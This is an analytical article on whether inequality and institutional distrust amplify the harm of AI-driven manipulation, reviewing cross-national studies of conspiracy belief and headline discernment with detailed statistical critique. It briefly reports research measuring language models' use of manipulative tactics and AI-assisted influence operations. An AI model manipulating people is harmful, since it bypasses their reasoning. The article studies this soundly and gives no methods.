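# Does Inequality and Low Trust Make AI-Enabled Manipulation More Harmful?

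## What does it mean to say that inequality and distrust amplify AI manipulation?

AI manipulation is the use of artificial intelligence to change people's beliefs or behavior by deceiving them, hiding the aim or exploiting a weakness. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make it cheaper because one operator can now produce text that used to take a staff of writers. Some researchers and policy writers argue that the harm will be greatest in societies with wide income gaps and little trust. Whether they are right depends largely on which of at least three claims they are making, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

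### Persuasion and manipulation

AI persuasion is a wider category than AI manipulation. It covers any change of belief or behavior caused by AI-written messages or conversation, honest or not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, reprints part of a conversation in which GPT-4 used accurate facts to try to change the mind of a person who believed that burning jet fuel could not have brought down the Twin Towers. GPT-4 agreed that jet fuel burns below the melting point of steel, then explained that steel loses about half its strength at 650 °C.

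*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion. In this account, rational persuasion offers reasons that the target can examine, while manipulation bypasses that examination by misrepresenting information or exploiting biases. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) puts more weight on concealment, arguing that the most dangerous manipulation works on people who do not fully realize how or why their judgment is shifting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence.

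Manipulation can use true messages. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence a target audience, whether or not the message is true. A true story about a hospital closure would qualify if a foreign operator posted it while posing as a local mother. Surveys can measure false beliefs far more easily than hidden motives, so most evidence comparing countries is about false belief, which is only a proxy for manipulation.

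Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two harms of manipulation. Trying to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs them even if the attempt fails. Manipulation does further harm only if it changes the target's beliefs or behavior in a way that harms them. Claims about inequality and distrust concern this further harm, because a deceptive message is just as deceptive in a trusting country as in a suspicious one. The two harms are also not closely correlated, since in the DeepMind experiments how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how many people it influenced.

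### Inequality, trust and resilience

Economists usually measure income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where all incomes are equal, to 1, where one person has all the income. Many tables multiply it by 100. A Gini of 0.30 means that the incomes of two people picked at random differ, on average, by 60% of the mean income. At 0.50, the average gap equals the mean. The Gini leaves out wealth, housing and social status, and it measures the actual distribution of income, which citizens may misjudge. Shackelford, Douzet and Ankersen (2025), in *Policy Responses*, review research suggesting that perceived inequality may predict people's trust better than actual inequality does.

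Surveys measure two forms of trust separately, and a person can have a lot of one and little of the other. Institutional trust is confidence in bodies such as government, courts, news media and science. Generalized trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted.

Inequality and distrust also don't always occur together. Most of the studies of Europe and the United States that Shackelford and colleagues review find less trust in political institutions where inequality is higher, sometimes even among the well-off. But *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* reports slightly higher trust in scientists where the Gini coefficient is higher. Because a country can have one condition without the other, a test that combines them cannot show which one is responsible for an effect.

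Resilience is a society's capacity to limit the harm once manipulative content is circulating. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to include adapting so that fewer shocks occur, but it also distinguishes making a harmful event less likely from absorbing it better when it comes. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) separates vulnerability, the background conditions that predispose a society to harm, from coping capacity, the resources for responding straight after a shock, and adaptive capacity, the policies that change the odds over years. Under that framework, inequality and distrust would count as vulnerabilities, an election commission that can rebut a fake recording within hours would count as coping capacity, and lessons in judging sources would count as adaptive capacity.

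The scheme provides vocabulary but little evidence. Gandhi and colleagues develop it for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. Their general indicators of vulnerability cover economic development, state capacity, and democracy and peace, but include neither the Gini coefficient nor survey measures of trust. When they tried the method on Australia, they had no baseline for judging whether the country's results were good enough.

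### Who makes the claim

Goldstein and colleagues made an early version of this argument for language models, writing for Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory after a workshop with 30 specialists in October 2021. They argue that an influence operation can succeed without persuading anybody, because once people know that fake accounts are common, they begin to doubt authentic sources as well. This lower trust then makes propaganda easier. In a divided society, honest speakers struggle to win broad credibility, and propagandists can more easily tailor messages to narrow groups. Low trust also slows a society's response to a crisis, which may be all that a hostile government wants. This reasoning is plausible, but Goldstein and colleagues call their whole inquiry speculative, and they do not compare countries.

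ODI, a development think tank in London, reached a similar view from the study of democracy. Its essay argues that mistrust, inequality and governments that fail to deliver "supercharge" AI disinformation, and that rules for technology companies address the content but not those causes. Unlike bolder versions of the thesis, the essay also cautions that the mere presence of false information does not determine what people consume or how it affects their decisions.

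In *Disparities by design*, Schirmer, Walter and Horvát (2025) argue that structural inequality and justified mistrust amplify the impact of science misinformation. They point to the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, when false claims about climate change spread widely. Low-income Hispanic residents often relied on television, texts or conversations for wildfire news, and official information often failed to reach them in their language or in time. In the essay, they set out a research agenda and concede that far too little is known about how AI may be worsening existing inequalities.

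They also compare groups within one country, whereas ODI writes about whole democracies. The difference matters because poor or distrustful people may be easier to mislead wherever they live. In that case, a country's Gini would not help predict how easily its people are misled once we knew how many of them were poor or distrustful. Alternatively, inequality may affect everyone, so that even well-off people in an unequal country believe and behave differently.

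### Three claims in one

The thesis makes three claims. The levels claim is that people in unequal or distrustful countries hold more false beliefs. The amplification claim is that the same AI campaign adds more harm in such a country than elsewhere because of that country's social conditions. The priorities claim is that those conditions matter more than detection and provenance tools, meaning the classifiers, watermarks, signed metadata and labels that show whether an AI made the content or where it came from.

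Even if false beliefs are more common in unequal or low-trust societies, that does not show that inequality or distrust amplifies AI manipulation. The share of people who hold a false belief today has built up over decades through schooling, party politics and sometimes real scandals, whereas amplification concerns how much a new campaign adds to that share. A campaign could even add less in these societies, because fewer people remain to be won over where many already hold the false belief, and someone who doubts the evening news may equally doubt an anonymous account that attacks it.

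Amplification does not settle which remedy to prioritize either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign does 100 units of harm in a trusting country and 150 in a distrustful one. Raising trust in the second country to the level of the first would prevent 50 units of harm there. A detection tool that stopped 60% of the harm everywhere would prevent 90 there, so it would help more even though distrust amplifies the harm. If the tool stopped only 10%, it would prevent 15 units, and raising trust would help more.

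### Added harm as a product

The amplification claim becomes easier to test when added harm is written as a product:

added harm = people exposed × average shift in belief × damage per changed belief

If a campaign reaches 10 million people and raises the share who hold a false belief by 3 percentage points, it creates 300,000 new believers. The added harm is that number multiplied by the average harm per new believer, such as missed vaccinations, lost savings or misdirected votes. Social conditions can amplify this harm only by increasing the campaign's reach, its effect on belief, or the harm per new believer.

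Exposure is the least studied way that inequality and distrust might amplify AI manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that putting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, so anything that makes distribution easier should matter. ODI's essay says that technology companies pay less attention to the languages and contexts of the Global South when they moderate content. A campaign in a neglected language would presumably stay up longer. But this inequality is between countries and language groups, so the Gini coefficient, which measures income inequality within one country, would not capture it.

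Most people who call a society gullible are thinking of the average shift in belief. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India and found significant differences between the countries, so it is risky to apply one country's results to another. These differences are weak evidence about the effects of inequality or trust, because the three countries differ in many other ways.

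A difference in how common a false belief already was can be mistaken for amplification. Suppose 20% of people in Country A and 40% in Country B hold some false belief, and the same campaign reaches everyone in both. If it raises the share by 3 percentage points in each country, there is no amplification on this factor, even though the belief ends up at 43% in B and only 23% in A.

Now suppose the campaign raises the log-odds of belief by 0.2 in both countries. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of believers to non-believers.) Country A goes from −1.39 to −1.19, and B from −0.41 to −0.21. The share of believers rises by about 3.4 points in A, to 23.4%, and by about 4.9 points in B, to 44.9%. If the campaign instead converts one in twenty non-believers, the ranking reverses and the share rises more in A.

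| What the campaign does (invented figures) | Country A, from 20% | Country B, from 40% | Larger rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 3 points in each country | 23.0% | 43.0% | Neither |
| Adds 0.2 to the log-odds in each | 23.4% | 44.9% | B |
| Converts 5% of non-believers in each | 24.0% | 43.0% | A |

Each row describes a campaign that is "the same" in both countries in some reasonable sense. Under the log-odds rule, a high starting level does not always make the campaign more effective. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021) explains that a fixed push in log-odds moves a probability further when it starts near 50% than when it starts near 0% or 100%. At a starting level of 80%, the same push of 0.2 would add only 3.0 points, fewer than in Country A.

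Which of two groups is affected more can depend on how the effect is measured. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) simulate a company whose mentoring program lowers the share of remote workers who quit from 4.5% to 1.1%, and the share of on-site workers who quit from 46.0% to 32.1%. The program works far better for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but far better for remote workers as a proportion of the original risk (a 76% cut against 30%) and in log-odds. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* shows that if a campaign and social conditions both cause false belief, the campaign's effect must differ between countries on at least one of the additive and multiplicative scales. A researcher who tries both scales is therefore bound to find a difference.

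Rohrer and Arslan advise choosing the scale to suit the decision. A company that wants to keep as many staff as possible should count resignations. By the same reasoning, anyone who cares about harm should count people, which means using percentage points. On that scale, the log-odds row of the table shows amplification, provided that social conditions are the reason B started at 40%. The row is not evidence that B's citizens are more gullible, because each country received the same push.

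The nearest evidence on how much damage each changed belief does comes from the pandemic. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* compared 177 countries up to September 2021 and found fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another more, while the standard indices of preparedness showed no association with infection rates. If the link is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust might have cut infections worldwide by about 13% (range 6% to 18%) for trust in government and 40% (24% to 51%) for trust in other people. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, looked at a smaller set of mainly advanced countries and found fewer deaths where both kinds of trust were higher. Growing wealth inequality was associated with more deaths only before new variants appeared in late 2020.

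Casey found no role for hostility to vaccines, which suggests that trust may have affected whether people cooperated more than what they believed. If so, a rumor could do more damage in a low-trust country even if it convinces no more people there than elsewhere, because officials and neighbors already find it hard to act together. This is an inference, since neither study measured the harm caused by a false belief or involved an AI campaign.

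Small differences in the three factors would compound. If distrust raised each by 20% (another invented figure), added harm would rise by 73%, and a study of any single factor would probably miss most of that increase. The formula also leaves out the harm from operations that teach people to doubt authentic sources, which Goldstein and colleagues describe alongside operations that persuade. Such an operation may change nobody's mind on its topic, and so score zero on the shift in any particular false belief, but it lowers the trust on which the next campaign's results may depend.

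## Do people in more unequal countries believe more conspiracy theories?

People in more unequal countries seem to believe somewhat more conspiracy theories, but the evidence comes from surveys of about 20 countries each, and national income usually predicts the differences between countries better than inequality does. A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret work of a powerful group with bad intentions. Researchers measure conspiracy belief by asking people how far they agree with such explanations. *Social Psychology of Conspiracy Beliefs*, Salvador Casara's doctoral thesis at the University of Padua, cites a YouGov survey of 21 countries in which the share who agreed that a single group secretly controls events and rules the world ranged from 19% in Japan to 78% in Turkey.

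The levels claim predicts that these differences follow inequality. Salvador Casara expects them to because wide income gaps can make people feel that society is breaking down and that their leaders are illegitimate or ineffective, a perception sociologists call anomie. Even the well-off may feel it, since they have further to fall in an unequal country. People who feel this way look for explanations and a sense of control, and a story about a hidden enemy seems to offer both. Experiments can test whether inequality causes such feelings, but comparisons between countries can show only whether inequality and conspiracy belief are correlated.

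### Three surveys and the Gini coefficient

*The impact of economic inequality on conspiracy beliefs* (Salvador Casara, Suitner and Jetten, 2021) compared each country's average conspiracy score in three existing surveys with the country's Gini coefficient, and reported that more unequal countries had higher scores. Figures from the thesis's own analysis of the same surveys show how uncertain that result is.

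The three surveys used different questions. In a study published in 2018, the psychologist Matthew Hornsey and colleagues asked people in 25 countries about the deaths of John F. Kennedy and Princess Diana, the 9/11 attacks and a "New World Order" that plans to rule the world. A research consortium called PiCOM instead measured a general readiness to suspect plots, for example by asking whether seemingly unconnected events are often the result of secret activities. The thesis uses data from 18 of the PiCOM countries. In 2020, YouGov's Globalism Project asked people in 20 countries about a secret world government, global warming, contact with aliens, the AIDS virus and the Moon landing.

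The correlation between a country's Gini and its conspiracy score was .35 in the 2018 survey, .40 in the PiCOM data and .32 in the YouGov data, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. None of the three is statistically significant. If inequality and conspiracy belief were unrelated, correlations at least this strong would still appear by chance in 10% to 17% of samples (p = .131, .10 and .17), above the usual 5% cutoff. When Salvador Casara pooled the three, the correlation was .36 and statistically significant (p = .009).

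The three non-significant results are weak evidence against a link. Even if the true correlation were .35, a sample of 20 countries would produce a significant result only about a third of the time. An observed correlation of .35 across 20 countries has a 95% confidence interval of about −.11 to .69, which is compatible with both no relationship and a strong one.

The pooled p-value probably overstates the strength of the evidence. The calculation treats the three surveys as independent, but some countries appear in more than one, and Brazil appears in all three. Surveying the same country again adds another measurement of conspiracy belief, but the country's history and level of inequality are the same.

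The analysis may also cover fewer countries than the 25 the thesis states. A correlation of .35 with a p-value of .131 fits about 20 countries. With 25, the p-value would be about .09. The pooled p-value of .009 also fits 20 better than 25. The most likely reason is that some countries had no recent Gini figure.

### Brazil

Brazil's Gini was more than two standard deviations above the average in all three datasets. In the 2018 survey, that means above about 50 on the 100-point scale, against an average of 37. Salvador Casara showed that Brazil also had a large effect on the results, using Cook's distance, which measures how much a fitted line moves when one observation is left out. Without Brazil, the correlations rise to .64, .49 and .54, and all three become significant. In the 2018 survey, inequality then accounts for 41% of the differences in conspiracy belief between countries, up from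 12%.

The thesis's p-values without Brazil, .02 for the PiCOM data and .009 for YouGov, are a little too low. They match one-sided tests, which count only results in the predicted direction, whereas its p-values with Brazil match two-sided tests. Two-sided tests without Brazil would give about .046 and .017. Both are still below .05, though the PiCOM result is close to it.

The reason for dropping Brazil as an outlier is purely statistical, rather than a problem such as a recording error. Its Gini is extreme because the country is extremely unequal, which makes it the most informative case in a study of inequality. Brazil's conspiracy score was lower than the trend among the other countries would predict. This is evidence against the hypothesis, and perhaps a sign that the relationship levels off where inequality is very high. There is also no obvious reason to treat Brazilian conspiracy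 belief as a special case. *Conspiracy theories and their believers* (Stockemer and Bordeleau, 2025) found that the personal characteristics that predict conspiracy belief in Brazil are very similar to those in Western countries, but do not necessarily predict it in Lebanon, Morocco and South Africa.

About 20 countries are too few to tell whether Brazil is an exception or the first sign of a limit to the trend. The weaker set of correlations is probably the fairest summary of the three surveys, and the stronger set shows how much one country can affect the results.

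### National income

Unequal countries also tend to be poorer, so an apparent effect of inequality may be an effect of poverty. Hornsey, Pearson and colleagues (2022), in *Multinational data show that conspiracy beliefs are associated with the perception*, surveyed 6,723 university students in 36 countries. Students rated, from 1 to 9, how true it was that the official version of events very often hides the truth. For each standard deviation increase in a country's gross domestic product (GDP) per person, agreement was 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations lower, depending on which other variables the model included.

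Students who thought their country's economy was doing badly also agreed more with conspiracy theories. This association was somewhat larger, at 0.17 standard deviations, and it held among people in the same country. Hornsey and colleagues suggest that people judge their government's competence by the economy, and that doubting its competence leads them to doubt its honesty. They call this distrust potentially rational. They also acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, with conspiracy believers judging the economy more harshly.

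Their own survey offers the most support for a link between inequality and conspiracy beliefs. The Gini coefficient remained significant (0.11, p = .041) in the model that included students' expectations for the economy, while GDP narrowly did not (−0.11, p = .068). In the model that included students' ratings of the current economy, neither the Gini nor GDP was significant.

They then reanalyzed the three older surveys, using all 23 PiCOM countries, and GDP predicted conspiracy belief much better. The table shows correlations except in the last column, which shows how many standard deviations conspiracy belief changes with a one-standard-deviation rise in the Gini, holding GDP constant.

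| Survey | Gini (Salvador Casara) | Gini without Brazil (Salvador Casara) | Gini (Hornsey and colleagues) | GDP per person (Hornsey and colleagues) | Gini, with GDP held constant (Hornsey and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 survey | .35 | .64 | .15 | −.67 | −.25 |
| PiCOM | .40 | .49 | .41 | −.40 | .31 |
| YouGov | .32 | .54 | .32 | −.79 | .10 |

None of the reanalysis's estimates for Gini is significant, and they differ in direction when GDP is held constant. GDP is clearly significant in the 2018 and YouGov surveys and just short of significance in PiCOM (p = .051). The standard error of the Gini estimate for the 2018 survey is .23, which again implies about 20 countries. Hornsey and colleagues treated any country without a Gini score from 2014 to 2018 as missing.

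In the 2018 survey, the correlation between countries' Gini figures and belief in conspiracy theories was .35 in the thesis but .15 in the reanalysis, although both used the same survey answers. The main reason is probably that they used Gini figures from different years, so the result is fragile.

There is still a case for the inequality explanation. The reanalysis included Brazil, which strongly lowers the Gini correlation. Neither the thesis nor the reanalysis reports a result that excludes Brazil and holds GDP constant, which would be the most favorable fair test of that explanation.

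### Corruption, democracy and freedom

Corruption may be a better explanation than either inequality or poverty. *There are higher levels of conspiracy beliefs in more corrupt countries* (Alper, 2023) found, in four studies of 21 to 25 countries, that people in more corrupt countries were more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. The link remained when Alper combined the four studies and adjusted for other differences between the countries.

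Cordonier and Cafiero (2024) compared 26 countries in *Public sector corruption is fertile ground for conspiracy beliefs*. Public sector corruption predicted conspiracy belief even after they accounted for economic inequality, democracy, press freedom, unemployment, homicide and human development, which combines life expectancy, living standards and education. Their explanation is that theories about secret deals sound less implausible where officials often do make them.

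Inequality may still play a role. If wide income gaps let the rich buy influence, inequality may produce conspiracy belief partly through corruption, and a model that holds corruption constant would hide part of inequality's effect. If corruption instead causes both inequality and conspiracy belief, holding it constant is correct. We can't tell which is true from a survey taken at a single time.

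*Belief in science-related conspiracy theories is not just a matter of knowledge* (López-Navarro and Santos-Requejo, 2025) found that people in more democratic countries tended to believe less in two conspiracy theories about science. The study used answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries and territories, collected in April and May 2021, and scored belief in the two theories on a scale from 0 to 4. Each additional point on a ten-point democracy index was associated with a belief score about 0.3 points lower. Differences between countries made up 23.6% of the variation in scores, and the democracy index accounted for 62.1% of that part.

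They did not test inequality. Democracy was the only country characteristic in their model, and they warn that it is closely related to economic development, effective government and control of corruption. The result therefore shows that democracy, or something that varies with it, is strongly related to conspiracy belief in Europe, but it gives no reason to favor either democracy or inequality as the explanation.

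*Free from conspiracies* (Siemiątkowski, Gkinopoulos and Bilewicz, 2025) found less conspiracy belief in countries that scored higher on the Human Freedom Index, which combines 76 indicators of personal, civil and economic freedom. One of its two cross-national comparisons used the same 36-country student survey in which Hornsey and colleagues had found an effect of GDP, so the same data support both an economic and a political explanation.

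Some of these explanations have lost statistical significance when researchers tested them together in one model. Bertin, Tognon and colleagues (2026) compared up to 68 countries and found more belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories where people had less freedom of speech. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Conspiracy beliefs are higher in societies with lower freedom of speech* that this link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for corruption and democracy.

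Hornsey and Pearson (2022) reviewed this research and added their own analyses in *Cross-national differences in willingness to believe conspiracy theories*. They found reasonably consistent evidence that conspiracy belief is higher in countries that are more corrupt, poorer and more collectivist (putting more weight on the group than on the individual). They found only "some evidence" that it is higher in more unequal or more authoritarian countries, and called the evidence base thin for both. The 2025 European study has since strengthened the evidence on authoritarianism, but nothing comparable has appeared for inequality.

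### Why 20 countries are not enough

A survey of 37,079 people in 38 countries provides a large sample for comparing people, but a sample of only 38 for comparing countries by democracy or inequality. Everyone in Sweden has the same democracy score and the same Gini coefficient, so interviewing another 10,000 Swedes would measure Swedish opinion more precisely but add no information about inequality.

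A small number of countries also limits how many explanations a model can compare. Cordonier and Cafiero had 26 countries and seven country characteristics, or fewer than four countries for each. In an earlier study, Cordonier, Cafiero and Bronner (2021) found that democracy, unemployment and perceived corruption explained more than 70% of the differences in conspiracy belief between 22 countries. But they used stepwise regression, which adds or removes variables according to how well they fit the data. With only 22 countries, some variables will fit well by chance, so the 70% is probably too high, and the same method may select different variables in another sample.

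These country characteristics also tend to be correlated with one another (collinearity), which makes the estimate for each less precise when they are in the same model. In the 36-country survey, the correlation between GDP and the Gini was −.48, which reduces precision about as much as losing a quarter of the countries would. GDP and the human development index have a correlation of .82, which is like losing two-thirds of them. When Hornsey and colleagues entered GDP and the index in one model, neither was significant, although each had predicted conspiracy belief on its own.

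Collinearity is a particular problem for the wider thesis about AI manipulation, because the countries people picture as unequal and distrustful are often poor and corrupt as well. We learn most from countries that break this pattern, such as a rich country with high inequality or a poor one with low inequality. A sample of 20 contains few of these, and a single unusual country can change the result a lot, as Brazil did.

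### What the surveys measure

The surveys also differ in what they count as conspiracy belief. Hornsey and colleagues object to comparing countries using questions about famous theories, because a theory about Princess Diana does not mean the same thing in China as in the United Kingdom. Someone who has hardly heard of a theory can still answer a question about it. If people in poorer or more unequal countries are more or less familiar with these mostly Western theories, the comparison will mix familiarity with belief.

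Their alternative was the general statement that official accounts very often hide the truth. This works better across countries, but Siemiątkowski and colleagues point out that it refers directly to the authorities, so it may measure suspicion of government more than conspiracy thinking in general. They therefore also used a survey of 44,458 people in 52 countries, with questions about COVID-19 that did not mention government.

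The general statement that official accounts often hide the truth is also sometimes true. Someone who agrees with it in a country with a corrupt public sector may simply be well informed. A high national score would then reflect what people have learned from experience, and would be poor evidence of whether they would believe a fabricated story. Using this statement to show that distrust of institutions leads to conspiracy belief would also be circular, since agreeing with it is a form of distrust.

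The European study has a smaller problem of the same kind. López-Navarro and Santos-Requejo gave 2 points for calling a conspiracy theory true, 0 for calling it false and 1 for "don't know". A country where everybody answered "don't know" to both questions would have the same average as a country where half the people believed both theories and half rejected both, even though a campaign would find very different audiences in the two countries.

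### From countries to people

Even if more unequal countries still had more conspiracy belief after all these corrections, that would not show that inequality makes individuals more likely to believe conspiracy theories. Inferring something about individuals from a pattern among groups is called the ecological fallacy.

A correlation can be much stronger among regions than among individuals, because regional averages smooth out personal differences and reflect whatever else distinguishes one region from another. Suppose, for example, that the correlation between scientific knowledge and conspiracy belief is −.5 among individuals and −.8 among regional averages. Someone who saw only the regional figure would think that knowledge accounted for 64% of the variation in conspiracy belief among individuals, when it accounts for 25%. *Beyond deficit and coexistence* (Süerdem, Zdravkov and Ivanov,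 2026) guarded against this error by analyzing European survey data from the pandemic at both levels. It found that conspiracy belief was part of the link between scientific knowledge and mistrust of science among both individuals and regions.

Most of the variation in conspiracy belief is between people in the same country. Differences between countries make up about 8% of the total in the student survey and 23.6% in the European one. If the Gini explained 13% of the differences between countries, as a correlation of .36 implies, it would explain only about 1% to 3% of the differences between individuals. Living in an unequal country would therefore be a weak predictor of whether someone believes conspiracy theories. A difference this small could still matter across millions of people.

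The pattern across countries could also arise simply because unequal countries have more poor people. López-Navarro and Santos-Requejo found that people in serious financial difficulty scored about 0.4 points higher, on a 0-to-4 scale, than people with no trouble paying their bills. If the share of people in such difficulty were 30 percentage points higher, a country's average would rise by only about 0.12 points. The typical gap between a country and the European average was about 0.75 points, so financial hardship alone explains little of that gap.

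That calculation probably understates the role of hardship, because their model also holds scientific knowledge and distrust of scientists constant, and hardship may affect both. The model also doesn't show how much of the gap between countries comes from differences in knowledge or trust. They measured each person's knowledge and trust relative to the national average, so differences between the national averages are absorbed by the country's democracy score.

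The student survey found no relationship between students' belief in conspiracy theories and their sense of their own social standing. This is weak evidence about the general population, because university students are mostly young and middle class.

A better test would compare people with the same income and education across countries, to see whether those in more unequal countries believe more conspiracy theories. It would need data on individuals from many more countries, ideally over several years. Some of the data for a first attempt already exists, because students in the 36-country survey also answered questions about wealth inequality, anomie and generalized trust. Hornsey and colleagues did not use those answers in their analysis.

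## Are people in unequal or distrustful countries worse at telling true news from false?

Inequality did not stand out as a predictor of how well people judged headlines in a 2021 experiment covering 16 countries. The evidence on institutional trust is less clear. Within the Netherlands, people who trust institutions more are better at telling true news from false, but the three countries that did worst in the 16-country experiment are ones where surveys usually find high trust.

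In headline experiments, people rate both true and false stories, so researchers can see whether they doubt the false ones more. Surveys of conspiracy belief can't show this because they contain only dubious statements. Someone who agrees in such a survey that the authorities hide the truth may be easy to fool or very hard to fool.

### Discernment and doubt

Truth discernment is how much more accurate a person rates true headlines than false ones. Skepticism bias is the tendency to doubt true news more than to believe false news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) uses two imaginary studies to explain why researchers need both measures. Participants accept 50% of true headlines and 20% of false ones in study A, and 80% and 50% in study B. Discernment is 30 percentage points in both, but participants in A mostly err by rejecting true news, and those in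 B by accepting false news.

If H is the share of true headlines that people accept and F the share of false ones, then:

discernment = H − F

skepticism bias = (1 − H) − F

Study A has a skepticism bias of 50 − 20 = 30 points, and study B's is 20 − 50 = −30, a bias toward credulity. If distrust made people more suspicious of everything, H and F would both fall, and discernment might not change. If distrust instead led people to believe more false headlines and just as many true ones, discernment and skepticism bias would fall by the same amount.

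### COVID-19 headlines in 16 countries

Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, recruited 34,286 social media users between February and April 2021. Each person saw 20 headlines about COVID-19, 10 true and 10 false, drawn at random from a pool of 15 true and 30 false. Studies that compare countries normally have to use different news in each, but because the pandemic was global, the researchers could show the same headlines everywhere. They took the headlines from sources such as the World Health Organization's list of COVID-19 myths and fact-checking websites in several countries.

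Only about a quarter of the participants, 8,527 people, rated the headlines' accuracy on a scale from 1 to 6. The others said how likely they would be to share the headlines, in some cases after a short prompt or tips designed to improve their choices. The comparison of discernment therefore depends on about 530 people per country.

On average, people in every country rated true headlines as more accurate than false ones. Discernment was best in the United Kingdom, followed in order by Brazil, Italy, South Africa, Australia, the United States, Spain, the Philippines, Argentina, Mexico, Russia, Egypt, Nigeria, China, Saudi Arabia and India. Ratings varied little between countries for true headlines but a lot for false ones. Participants in India believed the false headlines more than twice as much as participants in the United Kingdom did.

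Invented figures with the same pattern show what this means for the two measures.

| | Country at the top | Country at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Accept true headlines | 65% | 65% |
| Accept false headlines | 25% | 55% |
| Discernment | 40 points | 10 points |
| Skepticism bias | +10 points | −20 points |

Participants in the lowest-ranked countries were probably more credulous than those elsewhere, as well as worse at telling true news from false. This fits poorly with the idea that a suspicious public is the easiest to mislead.

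When Arechar and colleagues averaged the ratings of ten people, a true headline still scored higher than a false one more than 80% of the time in every country they studied, including India.

### Inequality and the ranking

The researchers also tested whether seven characteristics of a country predicted how well people there told true news from false: economic inequality, GDP per person, individualism, power distance (how far people accept large differences in power), corruption, political freedom and human development. People did significantly better in countries that were more individualistic, had more open political systems and lower power distance. The article does not list inequality, GDP or corruption among the significant predictors.

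The ranking fits the result for open politics. The top ten countries all hold competitive elections, while four of the bottom six (Russia, Egypt, China and Saudi Arabia) have authoritarian governments. The ranking fits inequality much less well. Brazil, with a Gini coefficient above 50, came second, and South Africa, with one around 60, came fourth. They rank among the United Kingdom, Italy and Australia, which all have coefficients in the 30s. India came last despite its low official Gini, though that figure is low partly because Indian statisticians calculate it from household spending, which is more even than income.

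With only 16 countries, though, the experiment has the same weakness as the conspiracy surveys. If the true correlation were .35, about the same as the surveys' pooled correlation with inequality, a study of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against a modest effect of inequality and better evidence against a large one.

How the researchers recruited participants matters more in unequal countries. They used an online panel matched to each country's age and sex distribution, but participants in some countries were much better educated than the population. In South Africa and Nigeria, the survey was available only in English. Such a panel probably leaves out many of the people who have lost most from inequality, which could partly explain why Brazil and South Africa scored well. It's hard to say how much this matters because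 the pattern within the panels was mixed. People with college degrees did slightly better, by 1.6 percentage points for each standard deviation, but people who placed themselves higher on the social scale did worse, especially those at the very top. Wanting more equal incomes made no consistent difference.

In one of the more detailed analyses, people who thought individuals, rather than the government, should be responsible for their own welfare were slightly worse at telling true news from false, and this gap was larger in more unequal countries. However, the analysis paired 20 personal characteristics with seven national ones, and about seven of those 140 combinations would look significant by chance alone.

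The analysis of countries was exploratory, too. In *A Comment on Arechar et al.'s (2023) "Understanding and Combatting Misinformation"*, Le Foll, Leung and colleagues (2025) recalculated the results from the original data and closely reproduced the figure comparing countries, but they had trouble matching the original article to its preregistered plan.

### How stable are country rankings?

The OECD (2024), an organization of mostly rich countries, found a very different ranking when it asked people in 21 countries to judge true and false content in an online game, the Truth Quest Survey. Swissinfo reports that 40,765 people took part and judged 60% of the claims correctly. Finland, the United Kingdom and Norway did best. Brazil, which came second in the headline experiment, was in the bottom two with Colombia.

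This ranking fits the inequality thesis better, because Brazil and Colombia are among the most unequal countries in the world. But Switzerland came third from last, despite moderate inequality and some of the highest trust in government anywhere. The United States and France were in the bottom third.

The two tests also score people differently. The OECD divides a person's correct answers by the number of claims they saw. If half the claims in such a test were true, a score of 60% would mean a discernment of 20 percentage points. If most were false, someone who rejected every claim would score well, even though their discernment would be zero.

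Results for the United States range from poor to excellent. ASIS International's *Who is Most Susceptible to False or Misleading News?* gives national averages from a third test, the Misinformation Susceptibility Test, for countries with at least 250 respondents. The top five were Finland (17.77), New Zealand, Sweden, Canada and the United States (17.64). The gap between first and fifth is only 0.13 points, and the test exists only in English, so the Finns who took it read English comfortably.

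Results for individuals are more consistent than results for countries. Younger and less educated people were more vulnerable to misinformation in a 24-country study, according to a University of British Columbia summary, and both groups were also worse at telling true headlines from false ones in the 16-country experiment.

The evidence is strongest that people in Finland and the United Kingdom are good at telling true news from false. Each country ranked first in at least one test and did well in every test for which these sources give its position. Yet Finns report a lot of trust, while the British report rather little.

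### Trust between countries and within one

International surveys of institutional trust usually place China, India and Saudi Arabia near the top and the United Kingdom well below average. Countries with high reported trust seem to do worse in the 16-country discernment ranking, at least at the extremes. Russia is an exception, because Russians have usually reported low trust in their institutions and also ranked in the bottom half for discernment.

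Some of this reported trust may not be real. In China or Saudi Arabia, a person may have good reason to give a favorable answer when a stranger asks about the government. Rating a headline about COVID-19 is less risky, unless the headline contradicts the official account. Fear is a less convincing explanation for the trust reported in India, where people criticize governments openly and vote them out.

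The way people answer surveys could also produce the pattern. Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says, which would raise both their reported trust and their ratings of false headlines. That habit alone would also raise ratings of true headlines, which barely differed between countries. Careless answering would pull all ratings toward the middle of the scale. If a country's panel had more people with each habit, the two effects could cancel out for true headlines and add up for false ones. Arechar and colleagues found that in every country, people who passed more attention checks were better at telling true headlines from false ones, so carelessness is a real possibility.

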